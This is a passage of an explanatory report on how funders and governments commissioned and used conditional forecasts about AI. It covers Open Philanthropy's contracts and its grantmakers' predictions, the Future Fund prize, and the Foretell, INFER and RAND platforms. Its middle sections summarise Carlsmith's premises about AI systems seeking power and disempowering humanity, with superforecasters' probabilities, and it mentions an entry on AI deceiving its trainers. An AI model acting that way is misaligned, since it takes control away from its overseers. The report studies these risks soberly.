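# How funders and policymakers have used conditional forecasts on AI

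## What a conditional forecast is and what counts as using one

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome assuming a stated condition holds, such as a 10 percent chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 if Congress passes no law licensing large AI systems. Forecasters write it as P(outcome | condition), where the bar means "given". Since the late 2010s, philanthropic funders, government programmes and AI companies have paid for such forecasts, quoted them and occasionally acted on them, mostly when choosing among policies, grants or product releases whose effects nobody could yet observe.

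Ordinary forecasts are of limited help with choices of that kind. Someone who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether any particular action would change that chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives this as part of the reason decision makers have underused forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of using betting markets to guide decisions, made much the same complaint in 2014. He told the charity evaluator GiveWell that many organisations have a department that produces forecasts and sends them round, but that the people who receive them don't always know how to act on them (GiveWell, *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014*, 2014).

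### An example in numbers

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require a licence for the largest AI training runs. The outcome of interest is a cyberattack, carried out with AI help, that does more than $1 billion of damage before 2030. A forecaster (like the numbers, invented) puts the chance of such an attack at 6 percent if the law passes and 10 percent if it fails. Those two figures make a conditional pair: two forecasts of one outcome, one if an event happens and one if it doesn't. She also gives the law a 25 percent chance of passing. Her baseline forecast, the probability of an attack with no condition assumed, then has to be

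0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 10% = 9%.

The baseline is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so a forecaster whose baseline is higher or lower than both has made a mistake.

The baseline can also hide disagreement about whether the law matters. A second forecaster could agree about the 25 percent and the 9 percent but put the chance of an attack at 3 percent with the law and 11 percent without it. A third could put it at 9 percent either way. In *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the forecasting website Metaculus gave this kind of hidden disagreement as a reason for its new question format. In its example, users gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56 percent chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Microsoft's Bing reached 5 percent of the search market, and a 44 percent chance if Bing did not.

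The difference between the two probabilities in a pair may not be a causal effect, which is how much an action itself changes the probability of the outcome. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that the probability of A given B is a different quantity from the probability of A if someone brings B about.

### Panels, tournaments and markets

The most direct way to obtain conditional forecasts is to recruit a panel, a group of people who give forecasts and reasons on set questions, usually for pay. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *About FRI* that it builds such panels on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk, and makes "conditional policy forecasts" to identify promising policies. This can take a lot of work. For one of the institute's studies, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three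 skilled generalists. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that figure. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight generalists then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. This produced a large set of conditional pairs, with warning signs and a few safety measures as the conditions.

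Whoever commissions a panel gets the forecasters' reasons and controls the exact wording of the questions. Reasons help most where people start from different priors (the probabilities they hold before considering new evidence), because they can expose a crux, a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing people closer together. The weakness of a panel is its small size. This study had only eight people, and the specialists were all highly concerned about AI while the generalists were all relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues could not separate forecasting skill from prior opinion.

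Those generalists were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The idea grew out of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, his work found that choosing strong forecasters, training them and pooling their answers makes forecasts more accurate on topics such as elections and geopolitical crises. The company Good Judgment Inc. officially awards the label. Seven of the eight had it, and the eighth had a comparable record. Others use the term more loosely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recent AI studies use "superforecaster-level" for the pooled accuracy of a group of professional forecasters.

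Domain experts, by contrast, are chosen for a panel because they know the subject, and they need no forecasting record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, interprets the literature as showing that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own area. It is less clear how far this applies to AI policy, because generalists' records come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on questions such as human extinction by 2100.

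A forecaster's track record depends on calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration is not enough, since someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day will be calibrated but won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Tournaments therefore commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two components of the score: calibration, and the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

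A tournament sets many forecasters the same questions and ranks them by accuracy. Metaculus ran one made of conditional pairs, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), from October 2023 to the end of 2024. Decision makers can use the results to see how accurate a forecaster or a whole crowd has been. But the organiser picks the questions, which may not be relevant to the decision. McCaslin and colleagues compared their interview-based questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk. The same eight superforecasters were the judges and the measure was the institute's own, so the finding that the interview-based questions were more informative is more reliable than the estimate of how much more.

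The remaining route is a conditional market, in which people trade on an outcome and the operator cancels and refunds every trade if the condition isn't met. Take a contract that pays $1 if the invented cyberattack happens, with refunds if the licensing law fails. A trader buys at 6 cents. If the law fails, she gets her 6 cents back. If the law passes, she either collects the dollar or loses her stake. With a 25 percent chance of the law passing, her expected profit is

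0.25 × (P(attack | law) × $1 − $0.06),

which is zero exactly when she thinks P(attack | law) is 6 percent. The chance of the law passing drops out of the break-even price, and this is why an observer can read the price as a conditional forecast. That chance still affects how hard anyone will work to correct the price. A trader convinced that the right figure is 10 percent expects to make 4 cents per contract if the law passes, and so only 1 cent overall. For a policy with a 1 percent chance of adoption the expected gain falls to a twenty-fifth of that. Hanson told GiveWell that organisers usually have to subsidise prediction markets in some way to attract participants; an unlikely condition makes the subsidy matter more.

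A market gives a decision maker a price that changes as news arrives, but no explanation of that price. Someone who has to defend a decision to a committee may find a paragraph of reasoning from a panel more useful.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Metaculus scores only the half of a conditional pair whose condition came about. If the legislature rejects the licensing law, the 10 percent forecast is scored, but the 6 percent forecast, which was conditional on the law passing, never will be. The problem gets worse when people act on the forecasts. If a panel wrongly predicts that a policy will fail and the government drops it as a result, nobody can observe the error.

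The same gap can reward dishonesty. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a project manager choosing between two developers using two conditional markets, one for each possible hire. The markets put developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60 percent and developer B's at 80 percent. An expert thinks A's true chance is 70 percent and agrees about B. She can earn money only by correcting A's price, and she collects only if the manager hires A. If she raises A's price to 70 percent, B is still ahead, so the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70 percent, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert profits.

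Chen and colleagues found a fix and proved that nothing weaker works. The manager must choose by a lottery that gives every option some chance, then divide each expert's score by the chance of the option drawn. If an option with a 5 percent chance is drawn, for example, the score is multiplied by twenty. On average the multiplier cancels out the rarity, so experts have no reason to care which option wins and do best by being truthful about each. The fix is expensive because the smaller the chance the manager gives a bad option, the larger the possible payout to experts if it is drawn. And while a firm could perhaps hire by weighted lottery, a parliament is very unlikely to legislate by one. In practice, then, trust in a conditional forecast about AI policy has to rest on the forecaster's reasons and record on other questions.

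Distant end dates also delay scoring. Metaculus opened the institute's extinction questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), with an end date of July 2100 for the series. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments, so that an organiser can score them straight away. This rewards forecasters for knowing what skilled peers think, so nobody loses points for a mistake the peers all share.

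### Scenarios, timelines and if-then commitments

Many documents about AI contain an "if" but no conditional forecast. A scenario, for example, describes a possible future for use in planning and may include no probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible, serious attack without first agreeing how likely it is. A scenario yields a conditional forecast only when someone assigns a probability to an outcome within it.

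Timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, for example, AI researchers' median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. A date like that is normally a baseline, an average over every policy the world might adopt. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how the date would shift under different investment or diplomatic choices, which would make the forecast conditional.

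An if-then commitment is a rule of conduct. In the form given by the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or development if they aren't ready. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to estimate how likely X is, so people who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never can accept the same rule. AI companies use this structure in capability threshold policies, which are safety policies that tie safeguards to stated abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy in February 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published policies.

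Forecasts can still inform such a rule. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a hypothetical company that predicts when its models will reach the threshold and hires security staff accordingly, which uses a timeline forecast. A conditional forecast would help with choosing Y by comparing the chance of disaster under different sets of safeguards.

### A scale of use

Researchers who study the effect of science on policy have argued for decades about what evidence shows that someone used research, and the same question applies to forecasts. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) uses a scale with six rungs: sending results to practitioners, practitioners reading them, citing them, trying to adopt them, influence on decisions, and practical application. This scale starts with a researcher who has findings to pass on, but conditional forecasts often start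 with a customer's request, so a scale for them needs a different bottom rung.

| Step | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | A decision maker ordered forecasts on particular questions | A contract, grant description or statement by the buyer that identifies the questions |
| Received | The forecasts reached people with a say in the decision | A briefing record, or an acknowledgement from the recipients |
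| Cited | The decision maker referred to the forecasts | The document or speech itself |
| Weighed in a decision | The decision maker treated them as a reason for or against an option | Minutes, a memo or a first-hand account linking the forecast to that option |
| Changed the decision | The decision maker chose differently because of them | Proof of an earlier intention, and an account of why it changed |

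This report places each case at the highest step that a public source supports. A case can skip steps, since a minister may cite a forecast that no ministry commissioned. "Documented use" means any case where a public source shows that a decision maker commissioned, cited or acted on a forecast. The term covers very unequal kinds of use, and a commission alone shows only that someone wanted a forecast.

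Publication shows only that a forecast exists and that people could have read it, which isn't enough for even the first step. Funding is easier to mistake for use. McCaslin and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, for supporting their study. This shows that they received funding, but not that the funder commissioned those 75 questions for a decision of its own or that any grant depended on the answers. Open Philanthropy's forecasting page lists 31 grants worth more than $44 million and gives as a goal that decision makers take the resulting forecasts into account. The list is therefore evidence of spending to produce forecasts, with only a hope that they will be used. The page also reports that the funder's staff often predict the main outcomes of grants they approve, which is closer to use. These predictions are implicitly conditional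 on making the grant, though the page doesn't connect them to any particular decision.

People can cite a forecast that didn't influence their decision. Landry and colleagues distinguish instrumental use, where research leads to a decision that would not otherwise have happened, from conceptual use, where it changes how people understand a problem, and symbolic use, where people cite it to justify views they already hold. *Knowledge in process*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy, observes that symbolic use doesn't seem to fit on the ladder. Someone who quotes an alarming probability in a speech supporting a bill drafted months earlier has cited the forecast, but may not have used it in any other way. A forecast counts as weighed only if it connects to a choice that was still open. This test can miss conceptual use, which may leave no evidence of such a connection.

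The top step is the hardest to prove. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies of how health research affects policy. Some started from a piece of research and traced its effects, an approach that tends to neglect other influences on the decision. Others started from a decision and traced its sources, which captures the wider setting but often can't isolate what one study contributed. Neither approach has a control case, such as a second government that faced the same choice without the research. The best substitute is a dated plan from before the forecast, together with the decision maker's own explanation for changing that plan.

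The credibility of that explanation depends on who gives it. Landry and colleagues surveyed researchers about the influence of their own work, and a forecasting group describing its effect on a client has the same interest in the answer. An account from the client is more credible, although clients also like to look rigorous. Some uses happened in private meetings and will not appear in any public record. A decision maker who weighed a forecast carefully and then went ahead as planned stays on the fourth step, even if the forecast gave her the confidence to proceed.

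## Funders start paying for AI forecasts, 2018 to 2023

### Contracts with Metaculus and Hypermind

Open Philanthropy has funded forecasting projects since 2015, and by 2019 it was also buying forecasts about AI. In July 2019 it recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for work on forecasting the future of machine learning, according to *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Carl Shulman, an outside investigator, proposed the contract, and Open Philanthropy categorized it under potential risks from advanced AI.

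Hypermind, another forecasting company, received funding later. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists a $121,124 contract from March 2021 to run an AI tournament with Metaculus. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists a further $147,180 from the same month for forecasts on AI development. The funder doesn't normally publish pages for contractor agreements, so it may have bought more forecasts than the public record shows.

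The tournament had 111 questions, with end dates between six months and more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, written while he was on the funder's staff, Prieto (2023) sorted them into four groups: scores on AI benchmarks, computing power, the number of new papers in particular subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. These are all baseline forecasts, and Prieto describes no question that was conditional on a decision by Open Philanthropy or anyone else. A funder could use the answers to judge how fast the field was moving, but not to estimate how a grant would change that.

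By June 2023, 69 of the questions had a clear answer. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Their average score on numerical questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, even though the tournament paid prizes. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would score zero. Prieto also doubted whether some of the questions were relevant. For example, the computing questions relied on a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations and don't train AI models.

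Open Philanthropy commissioned these forecasts, and Prieto's analysis shows that they reached its staff, so the case reaches "received" on the scale of use. However, they were baseline forecasts, and Prieto mentions no grant that depended on them. Open Philanthropy went on to give Metaculus much more money. In May 2022 it recommended $5.5 million for the platform, hoping for better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, and it later added $3 million. Those grants paid for Metaculus to improve its service and were not tied to a set of questions.

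### Grantmakers' predictions about their own grants

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy's own staff were writing conditional forecasts as part of their ordinary work. When grant investigators recommend a grant, they write an internal case for it, with an optional section for predictions, each with a percentage and a date. For example, one investigator gave a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. The prediction is conditional on the grant, P(outcome | grant), and Open Philanthropy itself decides whether to make the grant.

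Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the results. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predicted events had happened, so an investigator who wrote "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.25. In a set of workshop slides, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into its parts:

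0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty of the outcomes) = 0.217

The miscalibration is tiny. Resolution, the skill of telling events that happen from events that don't, could have been as high as 0.25 if outcomes were split evenly. The investigators mostly knew how unsure they were, but had only a slight idea of which grants would hit which milestones. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Prieto's, suspected that this was because good resolution takes research, and the investigators made most predictions in seconds or minutes. Prieto also found them overconfident when they claimed more than 90 percent certainty, since those events happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contained just eight predictions, so the size of the error is very uncertain.

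The good part of the result also calls for caution. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could choose things that were easy to predict. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because the staff waited until a grant came up for renewal. The review also covers everything the funder supports. Prieto's text gives no count of predictions about AI grants, and none of its seven examples, which include vaccine trials and cage-free hens, is recognisably about AI. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether the staff predicted AI work better or worse than other work.

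Even perfect predictions would have left a larger gap, because they would not have shown how much difference a grant made. Suppose an investigator gives a 70 percent chance that an AI safety group will publish a useful method within two years of receiving a grant. If the group would have had a 65 percent chance without the money, the grant raised the chance by 5 percentage points. If it would have had a 10 percent chance, the grant raised it by 60. The investigator's calibration looks the same in both cases because she never forecast the outcome without the grant, P(outcome | no grant). Open Philanthropy knew about this problem. In a list of reasons for making predictions, included in the forum version of the review, it conceded that "we might never know whether our grant caused" a success, but said staff could at least check their accuracy.

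Adding a forecast of what would happen without the grant would be easy, but checking it would be harder. Open Philanthropy logged predictions only after it approved a grant, so nobody could score the no-grant forecast. It could instead record predictions about applicants it turned down and check their results two years later. Even then, rejected applicants are likely to be weaker than successful ones, so some of the difference in results would not be due to the money.

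The predictions were meant partly to make the investigator's expectations clearer to the people who approve grants, since "seems likely" could mean 55 percent or 90 percent. When a forum reader asked how much the predictions mattered in grant decisions, Prieto replied that he wasn't sure and would have to defer to the decision makers, but that he believed they treated predictions as one piece of evidence among others. He wrote more bluntly in his slides that not everyone on the staff found the exercise valuable, given "their disconnect from decisions". He added that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a forecaster can be right about many events that don't matter much.

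The forum reader pointed out that an investigator who wants a grant approved might inflate a prediction to help sell it. Prieto had a similar worry, that people who choose and score their own questions could game the results without meaning to. Only 2 percent of the predictions were about something bad happening, a small share given that investigators are also supposed to use the document to warn the approver.

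These forecasts went to decision makers along with the recommendation, so they count as "received". Prieto's guess about how approvers use them is not enough evidence to count them as "weighed in a decision". Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but says its grantmakers still often make predictions of this kind.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 another funder, the Future Fund, invited outsiders to challenge its own conditional forecast. The fund was a philanthropic project of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI was among its top priorities. Nick Beckstead wrote in the fund's announcement that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgment calls that outsiders had not scrutinised enough, and that being wrong about them would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He published the relevant probabilities and offered prize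 money to anyone whose analysis changed them by enough.

| Question | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) here meant AI that transforms the economy about as much as cheap systems that could do any human job would. "Catastrophe" meant humanity going extinct or losing most of its future potential. The numbers were Beckstead's own betting odds, and he warned that his colleagues might not share them.

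The 15 percent is the chance that AI destroys humanity's future if AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead gave no probability for AGI by that date, but he did say that he put about twice as much weight on a year near the start of the period as on one near 2100. If the weight falls in a straight line and adds up to 60 percent by 2100, the chance of AGI is 20 percent by 2043, which matches his own figure, and about 42 percent by 2070. The chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and then leads to catastrophe is therefore 0.42 × 15%, or about 6 percent.

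For anyone interested in decisions, the thresholds are the most useful part of the design. Before it saw any entries, the Future Fund said which probabilities would make it act differently, which most people who publish a probability don't do. The Fund still judged whether its own mind had changed, and Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. As a check, superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment Inc. were to review a selection of entries independently and could recommend awards of their own, including $200,000 or more for an entry that deserved one of the largest prizes.

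FTX filed for bankruptcy that autumn and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, added a note saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. This case rates as "cited" because a funder referred publicly to a conditional forecast and said that its priorities depended on it. Beckstead linked the forecast to AI funding as a whole but not to any particular grant, and the fund closed before anyone could see whether a different forecast would have changed its funding.

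Open Philanthropy started its own contest in March 2023, which drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and they received $25,000 to $50,000 each. One of the top prizes went to an entry arguing that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner argued that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its existential-risk tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. He did not report that the entries had changed any probability or affected any grant, and he wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

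### Superforecasters review Carlsmith's argument

Beckstead had recommended one analysis in particular as a guide to his 15 percent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written when he was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, broke the case for worrying about AI takeover into six premises. Each has a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true. In short form, they say that by 2070:

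1. *Timelines.* People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what holding power would let them do.
2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
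4. *High-impact failures.* Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. *Disempowerment.* This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe.* That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The probability that all six are true is the product of the chain: P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2), and so on. Carlsmith's numbers give

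0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

The Future Fund started a project to have superforecasters examine Carlsmith's argument, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc. $231,000 to collect the superforecasters' own probabilities on Carlsmith's questions, their predictions of when AGI would arrive, and their estimates of the chance that it would cause extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where others joined in. They made their last updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their medians with Carlsmith's own probabilities. Each running product in this table multiplies the probabilities in its column down to that row.

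| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together twice the probability that Carlsmith did. Their estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was close to his, at 10 percent against his 14. They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. Carlsmith thought it fairly likely that such failures would grow into a permanent loss of human control, while the superforecasters thought people would almost certainly stop them. Replacing their figures for disempowerment and catastrophe with Carlsmith's raises their overall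 estimate from 0.2 percent to about 4 percent, most of the way to his. A single overall probability would not have shown where they disagreed.

The superforecasters' headline figure was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians. The two figures can differ without anyone making an error, because the median of several forecasters' products need not equal the product of their medians. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, 90 and 10 percent, and 10 and 10 percent. Their products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. But the median for each premise is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 1 percent. A group's direct answer can also differ from the figure implied by its own chain of premises, and the survey included a question on whether the superforecasters' answers were consistent in this way.

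Carlsmith had listed several ways in which a chain like this can mislead. People find it hard to fully imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They may also avoid going near 100 percent on any premise, so that every extra premise lowers the product. And since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false, the product is a lower bound. On the other hand, a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may forget how many things have to go wrong. Some of the premises were also loosely worded. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith himself thought the premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market.

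On the extra questions, by contrast, the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead had said 15 percent on nearly the same question, and the Future Fund had promised $500,000 to anyone who persuaded it to move to 7 percent, just above the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 percent, although they had given 80 percent to the systems in Carlsmith's timelines premise. The definitions differ, so both estimates can be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap.

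By the time the results came in, he had raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent, at least ten times the superforecasters' estimate. He wrote that he had moved somewhat towards their view, but not heavily. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He was least inclined to defer on the premise that a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe, because that is partly an ethical question. These are fair reasons, though he also admitted that most of the people he discussed AI with were, like him, selected for being worried about it.

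The review reached the "received" level. Open Philanthropy commissioned it on stated questions and noted its publication on the contract page, and a staff member studied the results and adjusted his beliefs a little. Neither that page nor Carlsmith's account mentions a grant that the funder made, refused or resized because of the review, and no such decision is publicly known. The forecasts would have been awkward to use for grant decisions anyway, because every condition in the chain is a fact about AI or the world's response to it, not something a funder could choose. To compare grants, Open Philanthropy would have needed estimates that the contract didn't ask for, such as how far a given amount spent on alignment research would lower the 58 percent forecast on alignment difficulty.

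## Government forecasting platforms and who answers for a decision, 2020 to 2026

Governments can choose whether to restrict chip exports or license AI developers, so officials should have more use than most people for forecasts of what each choice would lead to. From 2020 to 2026, an American platform tried to supply them with forecasts on AI and related technologies. It began as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2022 it moved to the University of Maryland as INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), and it ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The software company Cultivate Labs ran the website throughout.

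### How Foretell broke up a broad question

When CSET launched Foretell in June 2020, it asked what the "technology-security landscape" would look like in 2025 (CSET, *Introducing Foretell*, 2020). No answer to that question could be scored, and *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explained how Foretell would replace it with smaller questions that had definite answers.

They started with three descriptions of 2025, which differed in how tense US–China relations were and how well the American AI industry was doing. For each, they listed "predictors", trends that would appear first if the world were heading toward it, such as rising tensions or growing Defense Department investment in AI research. They then chose "metrics", measurable quantities to stand in for each predictor. The metrics for US–China tensions were trade, visas for Chinese citizens with exceptional abilities, American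 public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

Foretell's users, mostly graduate students, forecast the metrics. The staff compared each forecast with a projection of past data and called the gap a "trend departure". To make different metrics comparable, they divided the gap by the projection's confidence interval, which is wide for a quantity that has always jumped around. For trade, the users expected $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion:

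142 ÷ 156 ≈ 0.9.

The other three metrics came to 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6. So the crowd expected tensions to grow faster than past data implied, which was evidence against the one scenario in which tensions eased. But the weights are a matter of judgment. Giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth raises the average to 0.8.

An official could treat a number like this as a warning that the world was changing, but it wouldn't help her choose a response. Page and colleagues did suggest that forecasts might narrow disputes such as how an export control would affect American chipmakers, but none of the metrics in their example was conditional on a policy.

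Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, then tried the approach with people who had a professional interest in the answer. The broad question was how relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would develop. Page interviewed and surveyed 17 people, and Foretell's *Issue Campaigns* lists participants from the Defense Innovation Unit, the House Committee on Armed Services, OpenAI and Anthropic. He used the interviews to derive two measures of the relationship (contracts, and the Pentagon's access to technical talent), six factors that might affect it, and 19 metrics. Ten of the 17 expected relations to improve over five years. The other seven, called "doubters" below, expected them to stay the same or get worse. Both groups and 382 Foretell users forecast the metrics, so Page could see which group the crowd agreed with.

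| Metric | Optimists | Doubters | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military use of a lethal autonomous drone within a year | 7% | 16% | 16% |
| Employee protest at a big technology company over Pentagon work | 38% | 56% | 25% |
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of big technology companies, 2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
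| Annual value of their Pentagon contracts, 2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.4 billion |

The gap between optimists and doubters was statistically significant only in the last three rows, where the crowd sided with the doubters. With so few people and so many metrics, one of those gaps could easily be due to chance. Making the drone question scorable also narrowed it. The wording preserved in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *U.S. distrust of military/government* required the military to acknowledge the strike, so a secret one would have counted as a "no".

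The crowd couldn't settle the sharpest disagreement about cause and effect. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger American tech sector would improve relations with the Pentagon, and none of the doubters did. Participants had only said whether each factor would help or harm the relationship, without giving probabilities. To put this dispute to the crowd, Foretell would have needed to ask for two conditional forecasts, the chance that relations improve if tech revenue passes some level and the chance if it doesn't. Page ended by recommending that the method be extended to forecast the effects of both pursuing and not pursuing a policy.

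### INFER, RAND and their government clients

In January 2022 the platform passed to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, a university centre in Maryland that the Defense Department funds. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, the laboratory's chief scientist promised users that policymakers would define the questions and that the forecasts would directly support policy and spending decisions (Russell, 2022). The money came from philanthropy, with Open Philanthropy recommending a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for the laboratory to develop two forecasting platforms. An agency could therefore take part without paying for the forecasts, so its participation is weaker evidence of demand than a contract would be.

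INFER named its clients only in general terms, as the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the State Department, "among others". Partners in those bodies helped choose the first year's subjects, which included American competitiveness in AI, microelectronics and the global AI race, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022). Adam Siegel, the head of Cultivate Labs, told the university's news site, Maryland Today, that every question was a high priority for someone in government. The site's article, *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*, does not identify any particular office that received the answers.

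INFER developed Foretell's method into what it called issue decomposition. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes how staff split a strategic question into "drivers", and those into "sub-drivers" where necessary, to find "signals", the events or quantities that forecasters could predict. Staff then combined the forecasts into a report, dashboard or index, because senior officials wanted the overall picture while analysts often wanted the individual results. INFER sent quarterly reports and issued alerts when the crowd's view shifted sharply, as it did in November 2022 over a predicted fall in Chinese chip production. INFER found that its readers valued the explanations at least as much as the probabilities.

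RAND took over INFER in February 2024 and launched it under its final name that September. INFER had planned to open a government-wide internal site in 2023, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described expansion to classified government sites as a future goal in its handover announcement.

The clearest AI case from the RAND period concerned lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon and are essential for making AI chips. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, began with the effects of American export controls on China. In an interview published by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, she described how she narrowed this to whether China could make the machines itself. Forecasters then answered two questions:

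- Would a Chinese organisation produce deep-ultraviolet machines of a specified type, able to process at least 140 wafers an hour, before January 2026?
- Would one produce or sell the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines, able to process at least 90 wafers an hour, before January 2030?

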